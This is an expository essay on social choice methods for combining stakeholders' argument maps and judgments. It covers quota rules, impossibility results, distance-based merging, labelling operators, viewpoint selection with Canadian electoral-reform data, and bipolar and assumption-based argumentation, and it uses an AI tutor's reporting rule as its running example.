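| A given set is admissible | Unanimous, grounded, anonymous, independent, monotonic; at least 4 arguments | Nomination only |
| A given argument is acceptable | Unanimous, grounded, independent; at least 4 arguments | Dictatorships only |
| A given set is the grounded extension | Unanimous, grounded, independent; at least 4 arguments | Dictatorships only |
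| A given set is a preferred extension | Unanimous, grounded, independent; at least 5 arguments | Dictatorships only |
| There are no cycles | Neutral, independent; at least as many arguments as participants | Only rules that give somebody a veto |

Under a dictatorship, the merged map is always a copy of the same participant's map. A participant has a veto if no attack can be included in the merged map without that person's support. The result about acceptable arguments holds for the grounded, preferred, complete and stable semantics and two others, whether "acceptable" means belonging to at least one extension or to all of them.

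Conflict-freeness is easy to preserve. If no stakeholder's map contains an attack between two members of a set of arguments, the merged map will not contain one either, because every attack in it comes from at least one stakeholder's map.

Nomination preserves admissibility for a similar reason. Suppose a set is admissible in every individual map. If the union contains an attack on a member of the set, whoever submitted that attack also submitted a counterattack from within the set, and the union keeps both. No higher quota q guarantees this. Suppose q − 1 people submit the attack P→R with the counterattack S→P, one person submits P→R with the counterattack L→P, and everybody else submits nothing. The set {R, S, L} is admissible in every map, but not in the merged one, because P→R has q supporters and is kept, while both counterattacks fall short of the quota and are dropped.

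Nomination can preserve the admissible sets that participants share and still leave R unaccepted, because participants may accept R as part of different sets. In the two-person example, the teacher defends R with S, while the parent accepts R alongside P, so they share no admissible set containing R. Nomination also preserves a stable extension if all participants agree on it.

The dictatorship result seems the most surprising of these, but its proof is short, and the tutor example covers half of it. A group of participants is a *winning coalition* if an attack survives when exactly those people submit it. Independence and neutrality together ensure that the same coalitions win for every attack. (The table doesn't list neutrality for this result because Chen and Endriss derive it from the other conditions, but they have to assume it for the veto result.) Now suppose the rule always keeps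 R acceptable when every participant accepts it.

1. *If two coalitions win, their overlap wins.* Let everybody submit L→P. Members of one coalition add P→R, members of the other add R→L, and people in both also add S→P. Each participant accepts R. The merged map contains P→R, R→L and L→P, which form a cycle of three attacks, and R is acceptable only if S→P survives to break it. So S→P must survive, though only the people in the overlap submitted it.
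2. *If a coalition loses, everybody else together wins.* Let everybody submit P→R, let the coalition add S→P, and let the others add L→P. All of them accept R, so at least one reply must survive.
3. *One person wins alone.* By repeating step 1, we find that the people who belong to every winning coalition themselves form a winning coalition. It has at least one member, because an attack without supporters cannot survive. Say the teacher is one. Then "everybody except the teacher" is not a winning coalition, so by step 2 the teacher wins alone. A coalition without the teacher never wins, and by step 2 again a coalition with the teacher always does. The merged map is the teacher's map.

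The attack R→L is hard to interpret, since a rule does not normally count against a reason for it. The theorem covers every map anyone might submit, including silly ones, and like Arrow's theorem it does not show how often trouble occurs in practice. But step 2 requires only that people agree on an objection and disagree about the best answer to it, which must be one of the most common situations in politics.

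The veto result has an even simpler proof. If nobody has a veto, then for each participant some coalition wins without that person. Arrange as many arguments as there are participants in a cycle of attacks. Put the first attack only in the maps of a coalition that wins without the first participant, the second only in the maps of one that wins without the second, and so on. Each participant's map is then missing at least one attack, so nobody's map contains the cycle, but the merged map contains every attack in it. With three people and majority voting, this is the Condorcet cycle that the three rankings of R, W and N produced.

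This matters because a map without cycles gives the same answer under every semantics. If each stakeholder's map is unambiguous in this way, the merged map should ideally be too.

The veto result no longer holds when participants outnumber arguments, as they would in most public consultations. Suppose there are n participants and m arguments. A participant whose map has no cycles can submit at most k − 1 of the attacks in a cycle of length k, so if everyone's map is free of cycles, the merged map can contain that cycle only if the quota is at most n(k − 1)/k. No cycle is longer than m, so any quota above n(m − 1)/m prevents cycles. For 1,000 people and 50 arguments, the lowest such quota is 981. Nobody has a veto under this rule, but it isn't much use, because hardly any attack on a controversial proposal will have 981 supporters, and nearly every argument is accepted when a map has hardly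 any attacks.

### Looking for the closest map

In *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007) reject the union of all the maps as a general method. If 999 people think that one argument does not attack another and a single person thinks it does, the union still includes the attack. Coste-Marquis and colleagues propose looking instead for the map that is closest to all the submitted maps taken together.

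The *edit distance* between two maps is the number of attacks that must be added or deleted to turn one into the other. The obvious way to merge the participants' maps is to choose the map with the smallest total distance to them. In the tutor example with three people, the map that contains only P→R is one change away from each participant's map, for a total of 3. Adding one of the replies raises the total to 4, and the union of all the attacks has a total of 6. So the closest map is the one in which R is rejected.

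Coste-Marquis and colleagues proved that when all participants share the same arguments, minimising the total distance between the merged map and the participants' maps is the same as majority voting on each attack. Keeping an attack adds one point to the total for every person who left it out, and dropping it adds one point for every person who submitted it, so the majority's choice always gives the smaller total. If a vote is tied, both versions of the map count as results.

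Another method, called *leximax*, minimises the largest distance so that nobody ends up very far from the group, and breaks ties by the second largest distance and so on. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, 2019) gives an example with three participants in which leximax and minimising the total give different results. Minimising the total selects a single map whose distances add up to 5. Leximax selects four others, each at distances of 3, 2 and 1 from the participants, which add up to 6. The single map must therefore leave somebody at least four changes away, while leximax leaves nobody more than three away. In the earlier example, R is still rejected under leximax, because the map with only P→R is at distance 1 from each person and no other map does as well. In an earlier version of the paper, Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic (2015) tested both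 methods against a long list of desirable properties and found that neither preserves unanimous acceptance of an argument.

Constraining the search does save R. Coste-Marquis and colleagues allow the group to consider only certain maps, such as those without cycles or those that contain some unquestionable attack. The school could likewise require a map in which every argument that all participants accept is acceptable. Three maps would then tie for the smallest total distance, 4, each with P→R and exactly one of the replies. R is accepted in all three. The tie reflects the state of opinion, since the objection has an answer but the group has not settled which reply it is.

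The constraint works because it breaks independence. If nobody had submitted P→R, R would need no defence and the closest map would drop S→P, which has one supporter out of three. When everybody submits P→R, S→P appears in one of the winning maps, although it still has only one supporter. The group needs a reply only if it has kept the objection, and a rule that treats each attack separately cannot take this into account.

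Several merged maps can tie for closest to the maps the stakeholders submitted. If the teacher submits P→R and S→P and the parent submits only P→S, each attack has one supporter and one opponent, so all eight combinations of the three attacks are equally close. Coste-Marquis and colleagues let the group choose whether to accept arguments that are acceptable in all of the tied maps, in at least half of them, or in at least one. R is acceptable in five of the eight, so the group would accept it under the second and third rules but not the first.

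#### Arguments that some people have never heard of

Coste-Marquis and colleagues do not assume, as the quota rules do, that everyone judges the same arguments. This may be the most useful part of their work for a consultation. They distinguish a person who knows two arguments and sees no attack between them from a person who does not know one of them. Before merging, they expand each participant's map to include everyone's arguments. Under their *consensual expansion*, the map gains a new attack if everyone who knows both arguments agrees that it holds, and omits it if they all agree that it does not, or if nobody knows both. If they disagree, the map marks the attack as unknown. An unknown attack adds half a point to the distance whether or not the merged map contains it, so it works like an abstention.

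Suppose the teacher had thought only of L, the parent only of E and the pupil only of S. Nobody who knows S denies that it answers P, so the teacher and the parent adopt S→P, and everyone likewise adopts the other two replies. The three expanded maps are then identical, so the merged map matches them and R is accepted. The stakeholders submitted the same arrows in the earlier case, where R was rejected, and the two cases differ only in why some arrows are missing.

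#### The cost of the search

Counting votes on each arrow is quick even for thousands of people. Distance-based rules are generally intractable, as Chen and Endriss point out, because the number of candidate maps grows very quickly. Leaving out self-attacks, five arguments allow 20 arrows and so about a million maps, while ten allow 90 arrows and about 10²⁷ maps. A good solver would not check them one by one, and minimising the total distance over shared arguments without a constraint is just majority voting, which takes little computation. But the unconstrained version is also the one that rejects R. The school could probably run the constrained search for its five arguments. A national consultation with 300 arguments might have to accept an approximate answer, which would make it harder to explain to a sceptical participant why that map won.

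### Should unanimous agreement survive?

Delobelle and colleagues deny what has seemed obvious so far, that the school should adopt a rule that everyone accepts. In an example with the same structure as the tutor case, they consider it natural for the group to reject the argument that every member accepts. Each reply to the objection has one supporter and is disputed by everyone else, so it looks like that person's mistake. They ask us to imagine 100 people, each with a private reply that the other 99 think is worthless. In that case the objection is surely sound, and all 100 people accept the argument because each has made a separate error.

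Their case is persuasive for 100 people but weaker for three. Suppose that each arrow has a 50% chance of being right before anyone gives an opinion, and that each person judges each arrow correctly two times in three, independently of the others. A reply with one supporter and two opponents then has a one in three chance of being sound. The chance that at least one of three such replies is sound is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so the majority is probably wrong about R even though it is probably right about each reply. The chance falls to 59% with four people and four replies, 45% with five, and practically zero with 100. Preservation is therefore a sensible requirement for a small committee, but a poor one for a large group in which every member has a different reply.

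This assumes that there is a fact about whether advance notice answers a privacy objection, which is doubtful for many disputes about values. It also assumes that leaving out an arrow means denying it. In a real consultation, people leave arrows out because they are tired or because they stopped looking after finding one good reply. Organisers should let participants choose between "attacks", "does not attack" and "don't know". Otherwise, the school cannot tell whether three people refute one another or have never considered one another's points.

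The group should also sometimes overrule its members. Coste-Marquis and colleagues observe that everybody may accept an argument for bad reasons, for instance because each person does not know about an attack on it. The example with C may be such a case. The teacher has not considered that pupils cannot refuse, and the pupil has not seen that privacy counts against the rule. If each would agree with the other's point on hearing it, they were both wrong about R. Merging the maps has the advantage of revealing this mistake, which a vote on the conclusion would have missed.

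A body that writes AI rules should probably merge the maps, check whether the result contradicts anything that everybody accepts, and go back to the participants if it does. The school could show the teacher, the parent and the pupil one another's replies and ask again. If they still reject one another's replies but all want R, it can adopt R because they agree on the conclusion, in line with List's minimal liberal account. It should also record who relied on which reply. If a later version of the tutor sends the teacher the full conversation, E will no longer be true, and the school will know that the parent's consent depended on E.

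Besides its computing time, a rule without independence has the drawback that participants can no longer check whether an attack belongs in the merged map by counting its supporters. They may also have more to gain by misreporting attacks, since voting theorists have found a close link between independence and resistance to strategic voting. Preservation remains difficult with richer maps. For maps that contain support as well as attack, Dickie (2023), in *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions by Arguing*, could guarantee it only by significantly restricting the maps or the merging rule.

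*Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2016) merges the sets of arguments that people accept, rather than the arrows in their maps. In the tutor example, all three stakeholders accept the same set, so this approach leaves no conflict to resolve. The group may also want a single map that explains the result, but the paper describes producing one as a subtle problem.

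## Can a group vote on which arguments to accept?

People who agree on every arrow in an argument map can still disagree about which arguments to accept, but only if the map contains a cycle, because a finite map without cycles has only one complete extension. Two arguments that attack each other form a cycle, for example, and a reasonable person can accept either one.

Suppose the teacher, the parent and the pupil have settled on a map with two objections to the reporting rule R. One is P, the breach of privacy, and P and S (the advance notice) attack each other. The other objection is new, and so is the reply to it:

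- M: the tutor will mistake ordinary practice for graded work.
- T: teachers tag graded work in advance, so the tutor will rarely be wrong.

M and T also attack each other, because teachers may forget to tag. P and M both attack R.

Each person labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". Such a *labelling* is *complete* if each argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. All other arguments are undecided. A complete labelling corresponds to a consistent set of opinions. *Labelling aggregation* combines several people's labellings into one for the group.

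### One argument at a time

The obvious method gives each argument the label that most people chose for it.

| | S | P | T | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | in | out | in | out | in |
| Parent | out | in | in | out | out |
| Pupil | in | out | out | in | out |
| Plurality | in | out | in | out | out |

The group's labelling is not complete, even though each person's is. The group rejects both objections to R by two votes to one, which leaves no reason to reject R, yet it also rejects R by two votes to one. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, which extends a 2010 paper by Rahwan and Tohmé, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) give a counterexample with the same structure and call it a variant of the discursive dilemma. Argument-by-argument plurality meets eight of the ten conditions they set for a good rule. For example, it treats all participants alike and never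 gives an argument a label that nobody chose. It fails the other two because its result can be incoherent and it cannot settle ties.

Ties are more awkward with three labels than with two. Suppose a tied argument becomes undecided, and an argument gets two votes for "in" and two for "out". If one "in" voter then switches to "undecided", which was the group's result, "out" leads with two votes to one for each other label, so the argument becomes out. Awad and colleagues also prove that no tie-breaking rule works in general if it must treat all participants alike and all labels alike. Suppose equal thirds of a group vote "in", "out" and "undecided". The "in" voters then switch to "out", the "out" voters to "undecided", and the "undecided" voters to "in". The totals are the same, so a rule that treats participants alike must give the same result. But every vote has moved to the next label, so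 a rule that treats labels alike must move the result to the next label too.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, find the same incoherence in numerical estimates as in labels. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third, but the medians do not, because 106 thousand euros times 26 million workers is 2,756 billion euros and the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Apart from dictatorship, the rules they describe that always give a consistent result treat each person's judgments as a whole. *Global plurality* adopts the complete set of judgments submitted by the largest number of people. A *distance-based* rule adopts the consistent set with the smallest total distance from everyone's judgments.

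Neither method helps the school much. All three people submitted different labellings, so global plurality gives a three-way tie. If distance is the number of arguments labelled differently, the teacher's labelling wins with a total of 6, against 7 each for the parent's and the pupil's, and the school adopts a rule that two of the three people reject. If the map had left out S and T and the distance covered only P, M and R, all three labellings would have tied at 4. The outcome for R therefore depends on whether someone wrote the replies down as separate arguments, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether the school reports its pupils.

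### A position that every member can defend

Even a coherent result can leave members in an uncomfortable position. Suppose R faces three objections and each of three people accepts a different two of them. Plurality accepts all three objections and rejects R, which is perfectly coherent, but everybody then has to defend an objection that they think is wrong. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, set out to prevent this. They call two labellings L₁ and L₂ *compatible* if neither accepts anything that the other rejects:

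in(L₁) ∩ out(L₂) = ∅ and out(L₁) ∩ in(L₂) = ∅.

If the group's labelling is compatible with a member's own, the member can defend it in public without arguing against their private beliefs, but may have to defend some points on which they have no opinion.

Caminada and Pigozzi describe three methods, or operators, as the stages of a meeting. Under the *sceptical* operator, the chair goes through the arguments and records "in" if everyone says in, "out" if everyone says out, and "undecided" otherwise. The chair then reviews the record and changes an argument to "undecided" if it is in but has an attacker that is not out, or if it is out but has no attacker that is in. One change may remove the justification for another label, so the chair repeats the review until nothing changes.

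The *credulous* operator requires less agreement in its first stage. An argument is in if at least one person says in and nobody says out, and out if at least one person says out and nobody says in. The same review follows. The *super-credulous* operator adds a third stage, in which an undecided argument becomes in if all its attackers are out, and out if at least one of them is in. This stage also repeats until nothing changes.

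Suppose only the teacher and the pupil attend. The teacher knows about tagging but has no view on privacy. The pupil is satisfied with the advance notice but does not know how often the tutor makes mistakes.

| | S | P | T | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | undecided | undecided | in | out | undecided |
| Pupil | in | out | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Sceptical | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
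| Credulous | in | out | in | out | undecided |
| Super-credulous | in | out | in | out | in |

The super-credulous result accepts R, which neither member had accepted. Each knew the answer to one objection, and together they can answer both. This is a sensible way to use people's different knowledge, and a vote would not have accepted R because both members would have abstained. The extra stage also can't make the group accept an argument that a member with a coherent labelling rejects. If the group labels every attacker of R out, then by compatibility no member labels any of them in, so none of these members can label R out.

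The result is worse when the parent joins. The parent believes that P is in, S is out and R is therefore out, and has no opinion on T or M. The pupil and the parent now contradict each other about S and P, so both arguments become undecided. R starts as out, because the parent labels it out and nobody labels it in, but the review finds no accepted objection to it and makes it undecided. Only the teacher's point about tagging remains. The result would be the same if a thousand pupils disagreed with the parent, because the operators ignore how many people submitted a labelling. The group's labelling must be compatible with every member's, so any member can veto an in or out label, while leaving every argument undecided is compatible with everyone's views.

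Vetoes accumulate in a large group. Caminada and Pigozzi prove that if a group's members together submit all the preferred labellings of a map, the credulous and super-credulous operators return its "ideal" labelling, which accepts the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. They present this as a favourable result because the ideal labelling need not be empty, though on the tutor map it is. That labelling depends only on the map, so the organisers could have computed it without consulting anyone.

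The operators can also lose a verdict on which everyone agrees. In the earlier example of floating acceptance, two people accept R but answer P with contradictory claims about consent, so the group is undecided about both claims. The group then has no accepted argument against P, so P changes from rejected to undecided, and R becomes undecided too. Caminada and Pigozzi cite Horty's view that a conclusion is less secure when each camp has a different justification for it than when they share one. They also cite Nehring, who argues that unanimity should prevail when members have a common self-interest in the outcome, but may give way when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. The school's stakeholders will live with the tutor, so on Nehring's distinction their agreement should probably count. Unanimity might carry less weight in an expert panel that drafted rules on their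 behalf, because its role would be closer to that of a court.

### Several viewpoints in place of one

All of these methods require a lot of work from participants, who must label every argument coherently. People in an online consultation just click on the comments they like. Bernreiter and colleagues therefore start from approvals alone. Their *approval-based social argumentation framework* consists of an argument map, a set of n voters, and for each voter i a nonempty set A(i) of approved arguments, which may contradict one another. The method selects up to k preferred extensions, or viewpoints, that together represent the voters as well as possible.

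As before, a viewpoint π scores |π ∩ A(i)| / |A(i)| for voter i. A selection of several viewpoints gets the score of its highest-scoring member for that voter. The researchers use the maximum because they assume that each person, given enough time to think, would arrive at one coherent position. The score of π measures how well the voter's ballot fits the assumption that π is that position.

Some voters cannot score 1 under any viewpoint, so there is also a *core* score, which divides by the largest number of the voter's approved arguments that any viewpoint contains. With enough viewpoints, everyone has a core score of 1, but this includes voters who get that score by definition because none of their approved arguments appear in any viewpoint.

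Bernreiter and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the selection:

- The *utilitarian* rule maximises the average score.
- The *egalitarian* rule maximises the lowest score.
- The *harmonic* rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the sum.
- *Maximum coverage* maximises the number of voters who score 1.

In their illustration, four voters can have only one of three viewpoints.

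| | Scores of the four voters | Average | Harmonic sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Viewpoint B | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.725 | 1.23 |
| Viewpoint C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

The utilitarian rule and maximum coverage choose A, the harmonic rule chooses B, and the egalitarian rule chooses C. C seems unappealing because it halves the scores of two fully satisfied voters to raise the lowest score from 0.4 to 0.5.

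### Electoral reform in Canada

For the Canadian discussion, the researchers chose eight comments. Two favoured the existing first-past-the-post system, three proportional representation, two the single transferable vote and one a mixed-member system. In their map, the comment that proportional systems get nothing done conflicts with two of the comments for proportional representation, and the comment that first-past-the-post gives stable government conflicts with the third. The comments for the single transferable vote conflict with the one for a mixed-member system. These are three separate either-or choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 viewpoints.

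The published ballots come from 187 voters. When the rules can choose two viewpoints, all four choose one that combines the three proportional comments with the two on the single transferable vote. For the second viewpoint, the utilitarian rule and maximum coverage combine two proportional comments, the comment about stable government and the mixed-member system, while the egalitarian and harmonic rules combine both first-past-the-post comments and the mixed-member system.

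| | Average score | Lowest score | Voters who score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, maximum coverage | 0.9378 | 0 | 159 |
| Egalitarian, harmonic | 0.9360 | 0.5 | 154 |

The lowest score, 0, belongs to three people who approved only the comment that proportional systems get nothing done. The egalitarian choice represents them fully, but nine people who liked both stable government and proportional seats fall from 1 to 1/2, and a few others lose smaller amounts. Over all 187 voters, the two choices' totals differ by a third of one person's full score, which is too little to justify leaving three people with nothing.

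The two selections came from the same ballots and differ only slightly in the average, but they give very different impressions of public opinion. The two viewpoints in the utilitarian selection share the comments that seats should reflect votes and that proportional representation reduces partisanship, so an official might conclude that the country agrees on the principle and disputes the details. The two viewpoints in the egalitarian selection have no comment in common, which suggests that the country is divided between two systems.

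The viewpoints also include arguments that few voters approved, because a preferred extension includes every argument that fits and the score does not penalize arguments that the voter never approved. Only 16 of the 187 voters approved either comment on the single transferable vote, but both comments are in the viewpoint that every rule selected. A specification writer who copied that viewpoint into a rulebook would be adopting a voting system based on the approval of those 16 voters.

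### Which groups are entitled to a viewpoint?

Theorists of committee elections test whether a selection neglects a large group. With n voters and k places, a group of at least n/k people who share an opinion is entitled to one place. Bernreiter and colleagues adapt this test by counting a group as sharing an opinion if a single viewpoint would give every member a score of 1. *Strong justified representation* requires that, for every such group of at least n/k people, the selection includes a viewpoint that fully represents all its members.

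Sometimes no selection can do this. In Bernreiter and colleagues' counterexample, four voters approve argument a. Three of them also approve one further argument each (c, d and e), and no two of these can be accepted together. With two places to fill, any two voters are enough to claim representation. The voter who approves only a forms a group with each of the others, and these three groups each need a different viewpoint, but only two can be selected.

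Ordinary *justified representation* requires only that at least one member of each such group score 1. Maximum coverage always achieves this. Suppose no member of one such group, of n/k people, scored 1. The k chosen viewpoints would then fully represent at most n − n/k voters. If each of these voters is credited to one viewpoint that represents them, some viewpoint must be credited with fewer than n/k. Replacing that viewpoint with the group's own would raise the total, which is impossible because maximum coverage already gives the highest possible total.

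No rule that maximises a weighted sum of the sorted scores has this guarantee, including the utilitarian, egalitarian and harmonic rules. Partial representation counts under these rules but not in the test, so a group whose members all score 0.9 counts as unrepresented. The lack of a guarantee seems as much a fault in the test as in the rules.

For the Canadian voters, both selections pass the test, so it doesn't help choose between them. With two places, a group needs 94 members to have a claim, and both selections leave far fewer than 94 people short of a full score. The 18 people who approved only first-past-the-post comments would need eleven places to have a claim, and the map has only eight viewpoints.

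Research on choosing individual comments has found similar gaps. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) notes that a selection could apparently pass even if most people do not approve of its comments. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), when there are seven places, two very popular opinions may be enough to pass, which leaves the other five places unconstrained. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each selected opinion to represent roughly the same number of people, but the selection can still contain redundant opinions.

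### Simulations and running time

Finding the best selection is NP-hard under all four rules, so no known method is fast on every large map. The exact method lists all the preferred extensions and compares every possible selection of k. A *greedy* version picks the best single viewpoint, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the selection most. A solver can still take very long to list the extensions, but the greedy search is quick after that.

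Bernreiter and colleagues tested the rules on 2,750 simulated cases. They generated 50 maps with ten preferred extensions each, took five of those extensions as the true opinions in the population, and generated 20 ballots from each opinion with varying amounts of noise. Selections of three or four viewpoints did almost as well as selections of five, and going beyond five added little. Maximum coverage served the worst-represented voters poorly. The utilitarian rule gave almost as many people a full score as maximum coverage did, and the harmonic rule protected the worst-off almost as well as the egalitarian one. The researchers recommend maximum coverage to organisers who want justified representation. Otherwise, they recommend the utilitarian rule, or the harmonic rule for more fairness.

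The greedy versions lost little quality and were much faster. At every noise level, the greedy utilitarian rule averaged at least 99% of the best possible result, though the egalitarian version's average fell as low as 89%. On maps with 18 to 22 preferred extensions, the exact utilitarian rule took 5.6 seconds on average and the greedy version took 0.03. With 23 to 27 extensions, the exact rule finished only one case in 30 within the 45-second limit, while the greedy version finished all of them in a fraction of a second. The greedy version took 22 seconds to choose 64 viewpoints out of 256, but ran out of time choosing 128 out of 512.

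A group does not need 128 viewpoints, and selecting a few from a long list would take much less time. The number of extensions is a bigger concern, because each independent either-or dispute doubles it. The Canadian map has three such disputes, and a map with nine would have 512 extensions. The simulated voters were also easier to represent than real ones, since each started from a coherent position and then made errors. Even a random selection of viewpoints achieved a fairly high average score, so the scores of the worst-represented voters are better for judging the rules than the averages are.

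### From several viewpoints to one rule

A set of viewpoints describes a disagreement well, but the tutor must either tell the teacher or not, so the school could ask for a single viewpoint (k = 1). In the Canadian data, the best single viewpoint under the utilitarian rule is the one that all four rules had already selected. Its average score is 0.83, and 19 of the 187 voters score 0. Under the egalitarian rule, all eight viewpoints tie, because some people approved only a comment for proportional representation and others only a comment that contradicts it, so every viewpoint leaves somebody with a score of 0.

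It is usually better to examine what separates the viewpoints before choosing one. The tutor map has four preferred extensions, {S, T, R}, {P, T}, {S, M} and {P, M}, and only the first contains the rule, R. People may reject R for quite different reasons. The dispute between M and T is largely about facts. The school could run the tutor for a month without sending any reports, count how often it would have flagged innocent practice, and remove the losing argument from the map. This would leave two viewpoints, which differ over whether advance notice answers the privacy objection, a question that a trial cannot settle.

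Some of these remaining disagreements do not need a single answer. Viewpoints could help sort rules into the Model Spec's hard limits and defaults. A rule that belongs to every selected viewpoint is a candidate for a hard limit, while a rule on which they differ could be a default that each school sets for itself. The Canadian case shows why the ballots should be checked first, since what the selected viewpoints share depends on how the organisers selected them. A default also does not settle disagreements within one school, where the parent who objects and the teacher who wants reports disagree about the same child.

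At that point the school has to vote, but it can vote on whole viewpoints. If two are left, a majority vote between {S, T, R} and {P, T} gives the school a rule and reasons that support it, so the discursive dilemma cannot arise. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle again, as they did for R, W and N. The school should also publish the losing viewpoint, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. If it adopts R over the privacy objection and later learns that pupils never read the notice, it can use the parent's side of the map to see which part of the decision to reopen.

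## What changes when supporting reasons and assumptions are added?

The argument maps so far have no arrow for a reason in favour. The teacher wants the reporting rule R mainly because of G:

- G: reports help the teacher grade fairly.

On a map that contains only attacks, G isn't connected to anything, so the verdict on R stays the same even if the school later finds that reports don't help with grading.

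A *bipolar framework* adds a set of supports to the sets of arguments and attacks. A support, like an attack, is an ordered pair of arguments, and is written with a double arrow, as in G ⇒ R. The usual consistency condition is that no argument may both attack and support the same argument.

### One arrow, two commitments

Logicians read G ⇒ R in at least two ways, which *Collective Argumentation* (Chen, 2021) compares. Under *deductive* support, anyone who accepts the supporting argument must also accept the supported one, so the arrow means "if reports help fair grading, the tutor should report". Under *necessary* support, anyone who accepts the supported argument must also accept the supporting one, so the arrow means "the tutor should report only if reports help fair grading". The teacher could easily mean the first and the parent the second, in which case they would draw the same arrow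 but each would be committed to a claim that the other may deny.

The difference matters when somebody attacks one end of the arrow. Suppose a month's trial produces a new argument:

- H: grades were no fairer with reports than without.

H attacks G. On the deductive reading, this doesn't affect R, since people may want the rule for some other reason. On the necessary reading, R must be rejected if G is rejected. Chen calls this a *secondary attack*, because H attacks R by attacking something R requires.

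The privacy objection P attacks R, the argument that G supports. On the necessary reading, one can reject R and still accept G, the claim that reports help grading. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts G must accept R, so a parent who rejects R on privacy grounds must also deny that reports help grading. Deductive support also produces its own indirect attacks, called *supported attacks*. If "the report names the pupil" supports P, and P attacks R, then that statement also attacks R.

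Some links fit one reading or the other. The tutor can't report graded work that it can't recognise, so R needs some way of marking such work. If the exam board's regulations oblige the school to report, accepting that obligation commits people to accepting R. But neither reading fits the way people usually give reasons. *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)* (Lauren, Belardinelli and Toni, 2021) uses the example of the British debate over leaving the European Union, where arguments for leaving include that membership fees are too high and that the EU's immigration policies are bad for the British economy. The deductive reading implies that everybody who thinks the fees are too high must want to leave, while the necessary reading implies that nobody can want to leave without believing both arguments. Many voters would have rejected both descriptions. A person can think a reason is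 good but outweighed by others, and neither kind of arrow can express this because outweighing is a matter of degree.

### Deriving the arrows from assumptions

In *assumption-based argumentation* (ABA), people do not draw arrows at all. They supply three things, and the arguments and attacks follow from them:

- *Assumptions* are sentences that one may take for granted until somebody gives a reason not to.
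- *Inference rules* state what follows from what.
- *Contraries* state, for each assumption, which sentence counts against it.

An argument uses the rules to deduce a claim from assumptions. In the standard definition, which *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) repeats, one argument attacks another if its claim is the contrary of an assumption in the other.

The three stakeholders agreed earlier that the tutor should report if reports both help fair grading and respect pupils' privacy. Let V be "reports respect pupils' privacy", let V̄ be its contrary, and let K be "the report names the pupil". Two inference rules are enough for a small dispute:

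R ← G, V
V̄ ← K

The first rule gives an argument for R from the assumptions G and V. The second gives an argument for V̄ from K. This argument attacks the first because the first assumes V. The attack is on V, not G, so the teacher and the parent can see that they still agree about grading, which an arrow from P to R does not show.

A contrary need not be a negation. The contrary of V could be "the teacher can tell which pupil asked". The school can check whether that is true, whereas the negation, "reports do not respect privacy", only restates the parent's complaint.

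No rule in this example has G, V or K as its conclusion. Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, in *Non-flat ABA Is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation*, call such frameworks flat, meaning that their assumptions can be assumed but not derived. One assumption can support another only in a non-flat framework, because supporting an assumption means deriving it from another.

### Bipolar ABA and closure

*Bipolar ABA* is a restricted version of ABA. Every dot on the map becomes an assumption, including R, and every inference rule has exactly one assumption as its body, the part to the right of the arrow. The part to the left is either another assumption, which makes the rule a support, or the contrary of one, which makes it an attack. The attack by P and the two readings of G ⇒ R then become three different rules:

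- P attacks R: R̄ ← P
- G supports R, deductive reading: R ← G
- G supports R, necessary reading: G ← R

The *closure* of a set of assumptions A, written Cl(A), consists of A and every assumption derivable from A. A set is *closed* if it already contains all of these assumptions, so that Cl(A) = A. On the deductive reading, Cl({G}) = {G, R}, so {G} is not closed. On the necessary reading, {G} is closed and {R} is not.

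A set of assumptions is conflict-free if one cannot derive the contrary of any of its members from it. It is admissible if it is closed, conflict-free and attacks every closed set that attacks it. Only closed attackers count because objectors are also committed to whatever assumptions follow from their own, and a defender may attack any of these.

| | Deductive (R ← G) | Necessary (G ← R) |
|---|---|---|
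| Set that is not closed | {G} | {R} |
| Preferred extension if P attacks R | {P} | {P, G} |
| Preferred extension if H attacks G | {H, R} | {H} |

Even a very small framework can now have no complete extension, although every attack-only map has at least one. In the deductive column with P, nothing attacks G, so {P} defends it, and a complete extension must include everything it defends. But adding G brings in R, which P attacks, so there is no complete extension. There is also no *well-founded* extension, which Lauren and colleagues define as the intersection of all the complete ones. The well-founded extension replaces the grounded extension as the most cautious outcome, so a cautious body that relied on it would have no result to use.

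Bipolar ABA allows each rule only one assumption as its condition, so it cannot express R ← G, V, which has two. Splitting this rule into R ← G and R ← V would make either condition sufficient by itself. The "only if" half of the stakeholders' agreement can still be expressed, because G ← R and V ← R together require anyone who accepts R to accept both conditions. A specification writer can therefore record everything that a rule presupposes, but not a combination of conditions that would jointly justify it.

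### Voting on inference rules

Lauren and colleagues combine several people's frameworks by a vote on the inference rules. The participants share assumptions and contraries and differ only in which inference rules they accept. Quota rules work as they do for attacks. An *oligarchic* voting rule keeps each inference rule that every member of a privileged group submitted. It is called a dictatorship if the group has only one member.

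Translating arrows into inference rules before the vote prevents two people from appearing to agree when they mean different things. If the teacher means G ⇒ R deductively and the parent means it necessarily, counting arrows gives two votes for the same support. In bipolar ABA, the teacher submits R ← G and the parent submits G ← R, so each rule gets one vote. A quota of two keeps neither rule, while nomination keeps both. Keeping both obliges the group to accept G and R together or not at all, which is a stronger constraint than either person wanted.

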